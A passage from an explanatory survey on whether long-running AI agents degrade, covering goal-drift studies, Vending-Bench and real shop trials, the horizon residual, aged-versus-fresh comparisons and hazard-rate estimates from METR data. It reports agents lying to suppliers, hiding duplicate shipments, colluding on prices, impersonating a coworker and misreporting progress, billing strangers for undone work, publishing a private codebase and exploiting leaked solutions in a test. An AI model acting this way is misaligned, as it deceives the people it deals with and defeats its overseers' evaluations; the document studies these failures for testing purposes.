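An automated scan of 6,062 real tools flagged 608 (10%) as having settings that could drift in this way. Dabas and colleagues then tried to induce drift in a sample, again using memories designed for the purpose, and succeeded with 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged tools. In one case the agent made a confidential private codebase public.

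None of these experiments followed an agent over time, but a few biased memories among many neutral ones were enough to cause nearly the full effect. This suggests an aging test might find that an agent's choices can change abruptly after one conversation about saving money. The longer people use an agent, the more likely it is to have stored such a conversation.

Agents that write and keep their own tools also risk reusing them on tasks where they are unsafe. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that wrote a program to remove names and phone numbers from customer data. The agent later used it on medical records, and the program left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. In 25 pairs of tasks designed to expose this kind of error, eight models handled the later task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. That figure does not measure how often they would have made the same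 mistakes with a newly written tool.

### Goals under competing pressure

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent keeps to its assigned goal when its surroundings push it toward another. The agent manages a simulated investment fund. Its instructions set a goal, such as maximizing profit, and the messages it receives favor a conflicting one, such as reducing carbon emissions. No message directly tells the agent to change its goal. The paper measures the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its assigned goal, with and without this pressure. The drift score is the share without pressure minus the share under pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

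All four models that Arike and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, drifted. With ordinary instructions, scores were 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that the goal was its "one and only" goal reduced drift significantly in every case. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

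Newer models do much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with a different score,

D = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M)/T,

where A is the money in stocks that fit the goal, M is the money in stocks that conflict with it, and T is the total budget. D is 0 for a portfolio that fits the goal perfectly and 1 for one that fully contradicts it. It reflects the portfolio at one moment, so an agent can bring it back to 0 by correcting its investments. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed near zero apart from small fluctuations.

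However, many of these models also drifted when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues had them continue a GPT-4o-mini run for ten steps, given its history. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept pursuing the wrong goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

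A longer history could make recovery harder. In a variant of the test, the agent had to pursue low emissions as a temporary goal and then switch to profit. Models that took over from GPT-4o-mini after a 32-step temporary phase drifted more than those that did so after 16 steps. Most of them invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks, although their instructions required them to use the whole budget. An agent with a long history may similarly struggle with files and plans left over from an earlier goal.

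An agent's own history can also mislead it. When the researchers reversed the goal in the system instructions after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the original goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

These histories were in a single prompt, not in a memory that persists between sessions. Still, the takeover test resembles the common practice of upgrading a running agent's model while keeping its records. The new model may pick up drift from those records even if it had none at the start.

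### A simulated year of running a business

Most agent tests are much shorter than the working life of a persistent agent. A slide from the AI Engineer conference (2026) lists about 2,000 turns for Vending-Bench 2 and no more than 175 for the other benchmarks shown. In the original Vending-Bench, created by the company Andon Labs in 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending machine by finding suppliers, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee.

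Every model in the original test had runs that went badly wrong. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the agent usually misunderstood its situation, for example by believing that an order had arrived when it had not, and then got stuck in a loop or gave up. In one run, Claude tried to report the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime. The breakdowns occurred regardless of context window size, so a lack of room for the history probably does not fully explain them.

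A breakdown late in a run can have an early cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of other agent systems. The fault typically entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, but the agents usually ignored it. Claude annotated the runs, and most were only dozens of steps long or shorter, so the exact percentages may not apply to an agent that has been running for months.

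Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for an answer. The failure came from a bad decision near the beginning, which the agent might have made just as easily on its first day, but a tester who looked only at the end would see an agent that had stopped working after a long run.

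Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is harder than the original in some ways, because suppliers may try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. But it also gives agents better tools for notes and reminders. Each agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make money, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515. According to Andon Labs, the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of declining performance.

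The breakdowns of 2025 no longer seem to be a problem for the best models in this kind of test. Better note-taking tools may have helped, but the models also improved, since scores on the same benchmark rose from $35 with Grok 4.3 to $10,537 with Grok 4.7. A steady rate of tool use rules out an agent that stalls in October, but not one whose decisions become worse.

Other misconduct has persisted. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, made up prices it claimed to have paid elsewhere. GPT-6 Sol earned an average of $14,428, the second highest, and was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

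These examples are not enough to tell whether agents lie more often the longer they run. Opus 5.5 sent a false price list on day 200 of one run, and Grok 4.7 made a false claim on day 303, but Opus 5.5 also sent a false price list on day 6 of another run. Detecting a trend would require counting the lies in each month and comparing them with the number of negotiations.

When suppliers mistakenly sent Grok 4.7 duplicate shipments, it hid this from them and wrote the practice into its notes as a policy for later orders. A habit recorded this way could more easily become lasting drift. Deleting the note might end the habit, or the model might make the same choice again without it.

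Changing an agent's model can also alter its behavior more than months of use. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs judged Claude Opus 4.8 better behaved than its predecessors but found that Claude Fable 5 had moved back toward the deceptive behavior of those earlier models. Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing schemes in all six of its competitive games, while its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it.

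### Agents in charge of real shops

In Project Vend, a real counterpart to the simulated vending machine, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The agent sold some goods below cost and kept giving discounts after announcing that it would stop. Around April 1 it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver products while wearing a blazer. It then wrote down an imaginary meeting that explained the episode as an April Fools' joke, and went back to normal. The episode lasted only about a day, so it was not behavioral drift in the sense of a lasting change. The discounts are a more likely example of drift, though the agent may have been too generous from its first day.

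By August 2025, agents were managing seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Real customers create problems that a simulation may miss. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated one vending agent into giving away its entire stock. Because customers cause such failures, an agent like this would look worse in a busy month than in a quiet one even if it had not changed.

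Current models struggle with real businesses from the start. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven agents a computer and $300 and told it to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. One had billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and another had sent mass emails to job seekers. Almost all of them chose to spend most of their time asleep, one for over 40 hours in a row.

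In December 2026, Andon Labs published a similar test with newer models. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 lost money. The results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* give an average loss per business of $89 for GPT-6.2 Astra, $203 for Claude and $256 for Gemini. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing and came first because it spent the least.

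Three days is too short to show much about aging, and new businesses often have no customers in their first week, whoever runs them. But the two tests show that agents with almost no history can commit serious misconduct or stay inactive for long periods. Someone who found an agent inactive or sending spam in its third month would therefore need a record of its first days before concluding that it had become worse.

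Early success can be just as misleading. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) appeared after an agent had run a café in Stockholm for two weeks. A new café may attract visitors because an AI runs it, and that interest can fade even if the agent's decisions stay the same. Profit depends on too many other things to be the only measure of an agent's condition.

### Rath's simulated decline

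*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives more precise figures for long-term decline in systems where several agents work together, but they come from simulations, not measurements of real agents. Rath modeled how agents based on GPT-4 and two Claude models would behave across 847 workflows. In the simulations, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and task success fell from 87.3% in stable systems to 50.6% in drifting ones.

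If a simulation of this kind is built on the assumption that agents become less stable with each interaction, its results will show a decline. Running more workflows will make the decline statistically significant, but it won't make the assumption more likely to be true.

Rath's comparison is also partly circular. The study combines twelve measures into an Agent Stability Index, where 1 means perfectly stable, and compares systems scoring below 0.70 with those scoring above 0.85. One of the twelve measures is how often a human has to intervene, so grouping systems by score tends to put those that need more interventions in the low group. The reported increase from 0.31 to 0.98 interventions per task is therefore not independent evidence that drift causes interventions.

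How the rate of decline changes over time matters most for deciding when to test or reset an agent. In Rath's simulation, the index falls by 0.08 per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. The real agents that Zhao and colleagues observed instead changed sharply near the start and little afterwards. An operator who relied on Rath's curve might run most checks on old agents and miss the early period of fastest change.

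Rath also estimates that three remedies, one of which includes resetting unstable agents, would together reduce drift by 81.5%. That figure comes from the same simulation, so it should not be used in a reset plan. Rath's measures of drift are more useful because an operator can record many of them for a real agent, including its choice of tools, the length of its replies and how often someone has to correct it.

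## Separating degradation from more chances to fail

Suppose a coding agent has to make four repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time. If the repairs do not affect one another, it completes all four about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A tester who compares single repairs with sets of four will see the success rate fall by about half, even though the agent is as good at the fourth repair as at the first.

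An agent's chance of a failure-free record also shrinks with every session, even if its hazard rate is constant. To demonstrate degradation, a test has to show more failures than the extra work alone would produce.

### How ordinary errors compound

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and cannot correct its mistakes, it completes n steps with probability p^n. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to find the number of steps H at which success falls to a chosen level s:

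H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9% that rises to about 693 steps. A new model can therefore seem to fix an agent's degradation when it has only made each step slightly more reliable.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, gave ten open models 396 tasks, each in a new copy of its workspace. Average success fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks that take two hours or more. They argue that success falls faster than compounding predicts. For example, Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. Treating a task of 30 to 120 minutes as four short ones, the researchers predicted that the model would complete 0.758^4, or 33%, of these longer tasks, but it completed 22.2%.

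The same calculation for all ten models does not support their argument. Eight did better on these long tasks than p^4 predicts, and a ninth fell short by only about two points. The prediction is crude, because Khanal and colleagues did not test the parts of the long tasks separately.

### The horizon residual

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose basing the prediction on the actual parts of a task. The tester first divides the task into stages that a program can check, such as "change the data model" and "update the API". For each stage i, the tester starts the agent from a checkpoint at which the earlier stages are already complete and measures its success rate, q_i. Multiplying these rates gives the product baseline:

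P_expected = q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n

The same agent then does the whole task from beginning to end, with a success rate of P_observed. The horizon residual compares the two:

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

The residual is measured in nats because it uses a natural logarithm. A residual of zero means the agent did as well as predicted from its separate stages, and a positive one means it did worse. The residual can be negative if, for example, the agent learns from early stages or corrects earlier mistakes. If the agent with the four repairs completes all of them only 10% of the time, about a quarter as often as the predicted 41%, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or 1.41 nats.

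Peng and colleagues want testers to make the prediction before they run the full task, so that they cannot adjust it to the result. With several tasks, testers have to multiply the stage success rates within each task before averaging across tasks. Suppose that each of the two stages in one task always succeeds, and each of the two stages in another succeeds half the time. The correct prediction is the average of 100% and 25%, which is 62.5%. Averaging each stage across the tasks first gives 75% per stage and a prediction of about 56%.

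The residual can also be split by stage. If r_i is the success rate at stage i in full runs that have passed every earlier stage, then

Γ = ln(q_1/r_1) + ln(q_2/r_2) + … + ln(q_n/r_n)

For the four repairs, Peng and colleagues suppose terms of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, which correspond to these success rates:

| Repair | Success from a checkpoint | Success in the full run | Term (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
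| 1 | 80% | 65% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 80% | 49% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 80% | 44% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 80% | 72% | 0.1 |

The biggest shortfall is at the third repair, but the cause may be earlier in the run. The first repair could pass its own test and still leave out something that the third one needs. The later rates are also based on fewer runs. Out of 100 full runs, about 65 would reach the second repair, 32 the third and 14 the fourth.

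Peng and colleagues give an approximate variance for the whole residual,

Var(Γ) ≈ Σ (1 − q_i)/(m_i q_i) + (1 − P_observed)/(m_0 P_observed),

where m_i is the number of trials at stage i and m_0 is the number of full runs. With 50 trials of each repair and 50 full runs, the variance is 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.20, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 2.3 nats. Nine-tenths of the variance comes from the full runs, because only five of them succeed. A tester with time to spare should therefore add full runs instead of more trials of single repairs.

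The formula assumes that all trials are independent, but trials often share tasks or saved states. Peng and colleagues write that this sharing makes the formula understate the variance, but it doesn't always, because a positive correlation between the predicted and observed rates makes their log-ratio less variable. The bootstrap they recommend avoids the problem by repeatedly drawing whole tasks at random from the data, with all their trials, and recalculating the residual each time.

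The method works poorly for very long tasks. If a task has 50 stages, each with a 90% success rate, the product baseline is only 0.5%, so 100 full runs would more likely than not all fail even without degradation. The residual would then be undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by an observed success rate of zero.

### Harder stages and harmful histories

Peng and colleagues distinguish three reasons why an agent may fail more on longer tasks: ordinary errors compound, longer tasks contain harder stages, or the agent's earlier work makes its later work harder. Only the last is degradation. The product baseline accounts for compounding, but the other two explanations need their own controls.

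To rule out harder stages as the cause of lower scores on long tasks, a tester has to compare short and long tasks whose stages are equally difficult for the agent. The time a person needs is a poor guide to that difficulty. According to Khanal and colleagues, a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may require only 4 to 8 tool calls from an agent, while a software task of the same length requires 15 to 25. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

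Peng and colleagues suggest measuring the agent's success at each stage and then varying how much the stages depend on one another. A series of independent repairs gives the agent many chances to fail, but a mistake in one repair has few ways to affect the next. In a database migration, each change builds on the previous one. If the stages are equally difficult on their own, a larger shortfall in the migration than in the repairs suggests that earlier work is affecting later stages.

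Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks by inserting steps or joining separate tasks, and found that success dropped sharply after a few additions. They did not compare the drop with a compounding baseline, so it could have any of the three causes. A language model labeled the failures afterwards, and its labels agreed well with a human annotator's on the 40 failures that both labeled, but this agreement does not establish that the labels identify the true causes.

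Testing how an agent's history affects its behavior requires changing only the history. *When to Forget* (2026) saves an agent in the middle of a task, after some failed attempts, and continues the task with copies of it. One copy keeps the record of those attempts, another gets a summary of them, and a third has the record removed. The copies have identical files and environments and use matched random seeds.

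Without such a control, it is easy to mistake a symptom for a cause. Peng and colleagues cite a benchmark of very long software tasks in which none of the 71 runs with compaction succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the runs without it. Compaction may have caused those failures, or agents that were already failing may have worked long enough to need it. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) tests individual compactions directly. Most added only a little work, and a small number caused the severe damage.

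### Errors in the history at a fixed turn

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of a history's length from the effect of the errors in it. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so one early mistake did not make every later turn count as wrong. Late turns were also no harder than early ones.

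The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, most models were less accurate than at the start, which is an effect of length. Adding errors lowered accuracy further. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 performed almost perfectly with a long error-free history, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors rose.

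Errors in the history had no such effect on Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The models did not refer back to those answers in their reasoning. An agent that uses a reasoning model may avoid this problem, but it can't ignore earlier work that the next task depends on.

### Coding agents that build on their own changes

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of dependence with 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects, arranged in 100 chains of three to five bugs involving overlapping code. Seven models worked through the chains under three conditions. In the first, the researchers reset the code before each bug to include the correct fixes for all the earlier ones. In the second, the model kept its own earlier changes but started a new conversation for each bug. In the third, it kept both its changes and the conversation.

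Average success per bug was 58.9% with the correct code and 36.5% with the model's own changes. Keeping the conversation as well made little difference (36.9%). The table gives success by position in the chain for two of the models.

| Starting point | GPT-5.5, bugs 1 / 2 / 3 (%) | Claude Opus 4.7, bugs 1 / 2 / 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 61.2 / 70.4 / 75.9 | 60.0 / 68.0 / 72.0 |
| Own earlier changes, new conversation | 62.5 / 40.5 / 28.2 | 60.0 / 38.0 / 24.0 |
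| Own earlier changes, same conversation | 61.9 / 44.7 / 37.8 | 60.5 / 39.0 / 25.0 |

The models did better on later bugs than on earlier ones when they started from the correct code, so harder bugs cannot explain the decline. Having more chances to fail cannot explain it either, because each bug has its own score. The models did worse because of the code they had left behind. Starting a new conversation did not help, which suggests that restarting an agent without repairing its files would not help either.

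Jin and colleagues attribute 318 of 663 later failures to the models' own earlier changes, because the same models fixed those bugs when they started from the correct code. Some of the 318 may be due to chance, since a model can fix a bug once and fail on a second attempt from the same code, so the difference in average success is better evidence. When the researchers could trace a failure to one shared file, the earlier fix had usually left something out. They acknowledge that tests for later bugs sometimes require changes that the earlier bug reports never mentioned, so a small part of the decline comes from the benchmark.

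Success on entire chains fell only from 20.0% to 17.0%. Taking 20.0% as a rough prediction gives a residual of ln(20.0/17.0), or about 0.16 nats, even though success per bug fell by 22 points. A chain fails as soon as the model misses one bug, so later misses don't change the whole-chain figure. A persistent agent keeps working after a failure, so a test of it should score every session as well as the entire run.

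*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on larger pieces of work: 98 milestones from seven software projects. When agents attempted each milestone separately, starting from the project's official code, they scored about 80% or higher. When they had to build on their own code, the best overall score was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% when it attempted milestones separately and 21.1% when it built on its own code.

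Dividing 80 by 38 would not give a horizon residual, because the scores are not probabilities of success. They give partial credit, combining the share of required new tests that pass with a penalty for breaking existing features. The share of milestones with every test passed, a stricter measure, was at most 13.37% in continuous work. The 80 and 38 are also averages over milestones, but a residual compares predicted and observed success on a whole task. To calculate one, Deng and colleagues would have to multiply success rates along each chain of dependent milestones and then measure how often agents complete the chain.

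Their results still suggest that the agents kept their ability to do new work while the code deteriorated. The agents added new features at a nearly steady rate, but they also kept breaking existing ones, and the unrepaired damage accumulated.

### What the residual cannot show

A positive residual means that a full run went worse than predicted from its stages, but it does not identify the cause. The agent may have lost track of its goal, damaged its files or failed to recover from a mistake. The test design may also be responsible. A checkpoint labeled "update the API" gives the agent part of the plan that it would otherwise have to work out, and the separate stages may together allow more time than the full run. An agent may also complete a stage in a valid way that does not fit the official starting point for the next one.

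Different ways of dividing a task can give residuals with opposite signs, so Peng and colleagues advise testers to try several reasonable divisions and draw a conclusion only if the sign stays the same. They also warn that unreliable grading could easily produce or hide a small residual. In one audit they cite, a reviewer disagreed with specially written tests in 1.4% of cases, but with tests taken from the original projects in 32.4%, a high enough error rate to have this effect. None of the studies they reviewed had carried out the full procedure, so the method has no track record yet.

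### An aged and a fresh copy

Most persistent agents do many separate tasks instead of one long task with fixed stages. A simpler test for them is to give an aged copy and a fresh copy identical tasks. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, writes the comparison as

ΔP(t) = P_stateful(t) − P_reset(t),

where P_stateful is the success rate of the copy with its accumulated state and P_reset is that of a copy without it. Neither copy has harder tasks, and each task counts separately, so any difference beyond chance comes from the accumulated state.

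This proposed procedure combines controls from these studies. After 100 sessions, for example, the tester saves the agent's state and loads it into one copy, while a second copy starts with no history. Both use the same model version, prompts and tools, and start each task with the same files. The tester restores each copy to its starting state after every task so that the test does not age it, and runs each task several times to reduce the effect of luck.

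The restored copy has to behave like the original, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that researchers should measure whether it does before they blame a failure on an agent's history. In one check, all 24 replays matched the live run once Pakhomov and Nijkamp had also restored the position of a random-number stream.

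Suppose the fresh and aged copies each attempt the same 100 tasks once. The aged copy fails 12 that the fresh one completes, and the fresh copy fails 4 that the aged one completes. The aged copy's success rate is 8 points lower, but the margin of error is also about 8 points, so these 100 tasks would provide only weak evidence of degradation.

The comparison measures the benefit of memory minus its harm. In the 400-step experiment described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5's ΔP fell from 18 points at its peak to 8 at the end, so its memory still helped, but apparently less than before. A single comparison at step 400 would have missed the decline. Comparisons at several ages are also the first step in estimating whether the failure rate rises with age.

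The fresh copy may also fail because it lacks a fact the task depends on, such as the user's budget. The tester can include such facts in the request or add a third copy with a short, correct set of notes. If the third copy does better than the aged one, the aged copy's notes are doing harm, even if the aged copy still does better than the fresh one. To control for the length of the notes, the tester can add a copy with harmless notes as long as the aged copy's, like the neutral memories that Dabas and colleagues used.

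Giving both copies clean files tests the agent's memory but misses the kind of damage found in ChainSWE. To detect that damage, the tester can repeat the tasks with the files the aged agent has been working on. Finding the faulty part within the memory or files takes further tests.

An aged copy can also score higher for the wrong reason. *No Reset* (2026) describes a trial with a misconfigured coding environment. Agents that kept their history discovered how to look up the correct solutions in hidden records, and by the third task they succeeded every time. Agents that started afresh for each task never did this. A tester should therefore read some of the aged copy's successful runs as well as its failures.

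Finally, giving 100 tasks to one aged copy still tests only one history. In the refund case described earlier, a single customer apparently changed the agent's behavior. To learn how agents of a given type usually age, the tester has to age several separately, with different users or tasks, and compare each with a fresh copy.

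## Estimating whether the failure rate rises with age

If an aged copy of an agent fails more often than a fresh one, its accumulated state is harmful. Before scheduling resets, an operator also needs to know how the hazard rate (the chance of failure in the next session) changes with age, because scheduled resets reduce failures only if that rate rises.

The best-known estimates of a hazard rate for AI agents come from data on single tasks, not on long series of sessions. Within 18 months, analysts of these data concluded first that the rate was constant, then that it fell during a task, and then that success rates at different task lengths could not show which was true, because the data mixed easy tasks with hard ones. Mixing easy and hard tasks can cause the same problem in a test of persistent agents.

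### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced a measure called the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR has skilled people attempt a set of tasks, most of them in software, and usually takes the average time of the successful attempts as a task's length. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate:

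S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. In the original data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Newer models have much longer horizons. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

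According to METR, the horizon measures task difficulty, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 59-minute horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can work alone for 59 minutes.

### From a constant hazard rate to a falling one

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. Each agent then has a half-life equal to its 50% horizon, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ordinary errors that compound, as described earlier, would produce this pattern.

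A constant hazard rate also implies that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. People fit the pattern less well. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant rate would give about 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded on more than 20% of tasks that long.

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. The shape parameter k was below 1 for every model, which would mean that the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. Leading models had a k between 0.6 and 0.9, and people had a k of about 0.37. In February, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped his assumption of a constant hazard rate.

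With a Weibull curve, the 80% horizon is 0.32^(1/k) times the 50% horizon, which works out to 32% of it for k = 1 and 15% for k = 0.6. A lower k therefore means more failures on short tasks for the same 50% horizon. The choice of curve matters even more at high reliability. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as METR's. Ord concluded that nobody knows which curve is right, so 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

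If hazard rates really fell within a task, an agent that had survived the first few hours would be safer to rely on than one just starting, so restarting it would be a mistake.

### How easy and hard tasks hide a rising hazard

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) showed that the fits do not establish falling hazard rates. METR's tasks differ in difficulty even when they take people the same time, and this difference alone can make the rate appear to fall.

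The table describes an imaginary agent whose chance of failing rises every hour on both easy and hard tasks. Half the tasks at each length are easy and half are hard.

| Hour | Chance of failing in this hour, easy tasks | Chance of failing in this hour, hard tasks | Success on all tasks of this length | Apparent chance of failing in this hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 74.5% | 25.5% |
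| 2 | 2% | 60% | 58.5% | 21.5% |
| 3 | 3% | 70% | 50.1% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 4% | 80% | 45.8% | 8.6% |

On every task, the agent becomes less safe as it works. An analyst who sees only the success rate at each length would calculate the last column and conclude the opposite. The agent fails nearly all the hard tasks within three hours, so the apparent rate for the fourth hour mostly describes easy tasks.

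METR's tasks do vary in this way. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that when a model attempted the same task repeatedly, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. That figure would be about 60% if a task's length alone determined the chance of success.

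Zhao proved that, in a model where tasks differ in difficulty but share a Weibull shape k, a fitted k of 0.6 is compatible with any true k of 0.6 or more. Hamilton's fits therefore set only a lower limit on k, and adding more tasks of the same kind would not narrow the range. The human figure of 0.37 has the same problem. Ord had warned in a 2025 footnote about this effect of mixing tasks of different difficulty, and also noted that pooling people of different ability could make their hazard rate appear to fall.

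### What repeated runs can reveal

Running the same task twice helps separate the effect of task difficulty from that of a changing hazard rate. In the imaginary example, the agent succeeds on about 50% of three-hour tasks. If all those tasks were equally hard, two attempts at the same task would both succeed 25% of the time. Because some are easy and others hard, both attempts succeed 44% of the time.

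Zhao turned this into an estimate of k. If m(t) is the chance that two attempts at a task of length t both succeed, then

m(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

With a constant hazard rate, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at a two-hour task of the same difficulty. If k is 2, risk grows with the square of time, so two one-hour attempts carry the same risk as one attempt of about 1.4 hours. An analyst can therefore estimate k from the distance between the curve for succeeding on one attempt and the curve for succeeding on both of two attempts. The method assumes that attempts at the same task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

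When Zhao applied the method to METR's public data, none of the main analyses gave a 95% interval for k entirely below 1, and some suggested a rising hazard rate. In METR's first data release, all five leading models had intervals entirely above 1, even when Zhao compared only attempts from different batches to avoid shared glitches. For GPT-5, the estimate was about 3.3 (interval 1.9 to 8.1).

The second release gave less consistent results. Nine of ten leading models had intervals above 1 in the basic analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks with measured rather than estimated human times. The evidence for a rising rate therefore depends on which tasks the analyst includes.

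Human minutes are also an uneven measure of how difficult a task is for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for the models. Over that range, longer tasks carry hardly any more risk of failure, so the hazard rate per human minute appears to fall whatever the agent is doing.

Errors in human times distort the shape parameter k only if they vary with task length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that accounting for failed human attempts would lengthen horizons by 28% to 47%. If that correction multiplied all times by the same factor, it would change the horizon but not k.

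### The prefix assumption

Even with repeated runs, analysts can't estimate how the hazard rate changes within a task unless they assume that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. Analysts need it because each METR task has only one length, so they have to compare different tasks. If long tasks are harder from the first minute, the success rate will fall steeply with length even if the agent doesn't get worse as it works.

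Zhao tested the assumption with chains of simple arithmetic. The model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients, and at each step it had to multiply the previous result by one coefficient and add another. A 24-step task was the first 24 steps of a 48-step task, so any difference on those steps had to come from the task's length. Each experiment used 100 new chains, with eight attempts at each length, and Zhao fixed the design and main analyses in advance.

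| Experiment | Model | Lengths compared (steps) | Loss of accuracy on the shared steps in the longer task (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, same sampling setting | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, recommended setting | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Breakdown of causes | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 (5.1 to 14.1) |
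| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 (26.0 to 36.7) |

The assumption failed in all four experiments. In the pilot, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short task but only 573 of 800 at the long one.

The longer lists were the largest cause of the loss. They accounted for most of it in Qwen3-8B, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt, and about half of it in gpt-oss-20b. Zhao could not tell whether the models had trouble finding the right coefficient in a longer list or made more mistakes because their reasoning was longer.

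The hazard rate also rose within the long tasks, at least for some chains. This comparison used two points in the same attempts, so it did not need the prefix assumption. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, its error rate returned to the level of a short task, but this fresh start helped only because the model was given the correct intermediate result.

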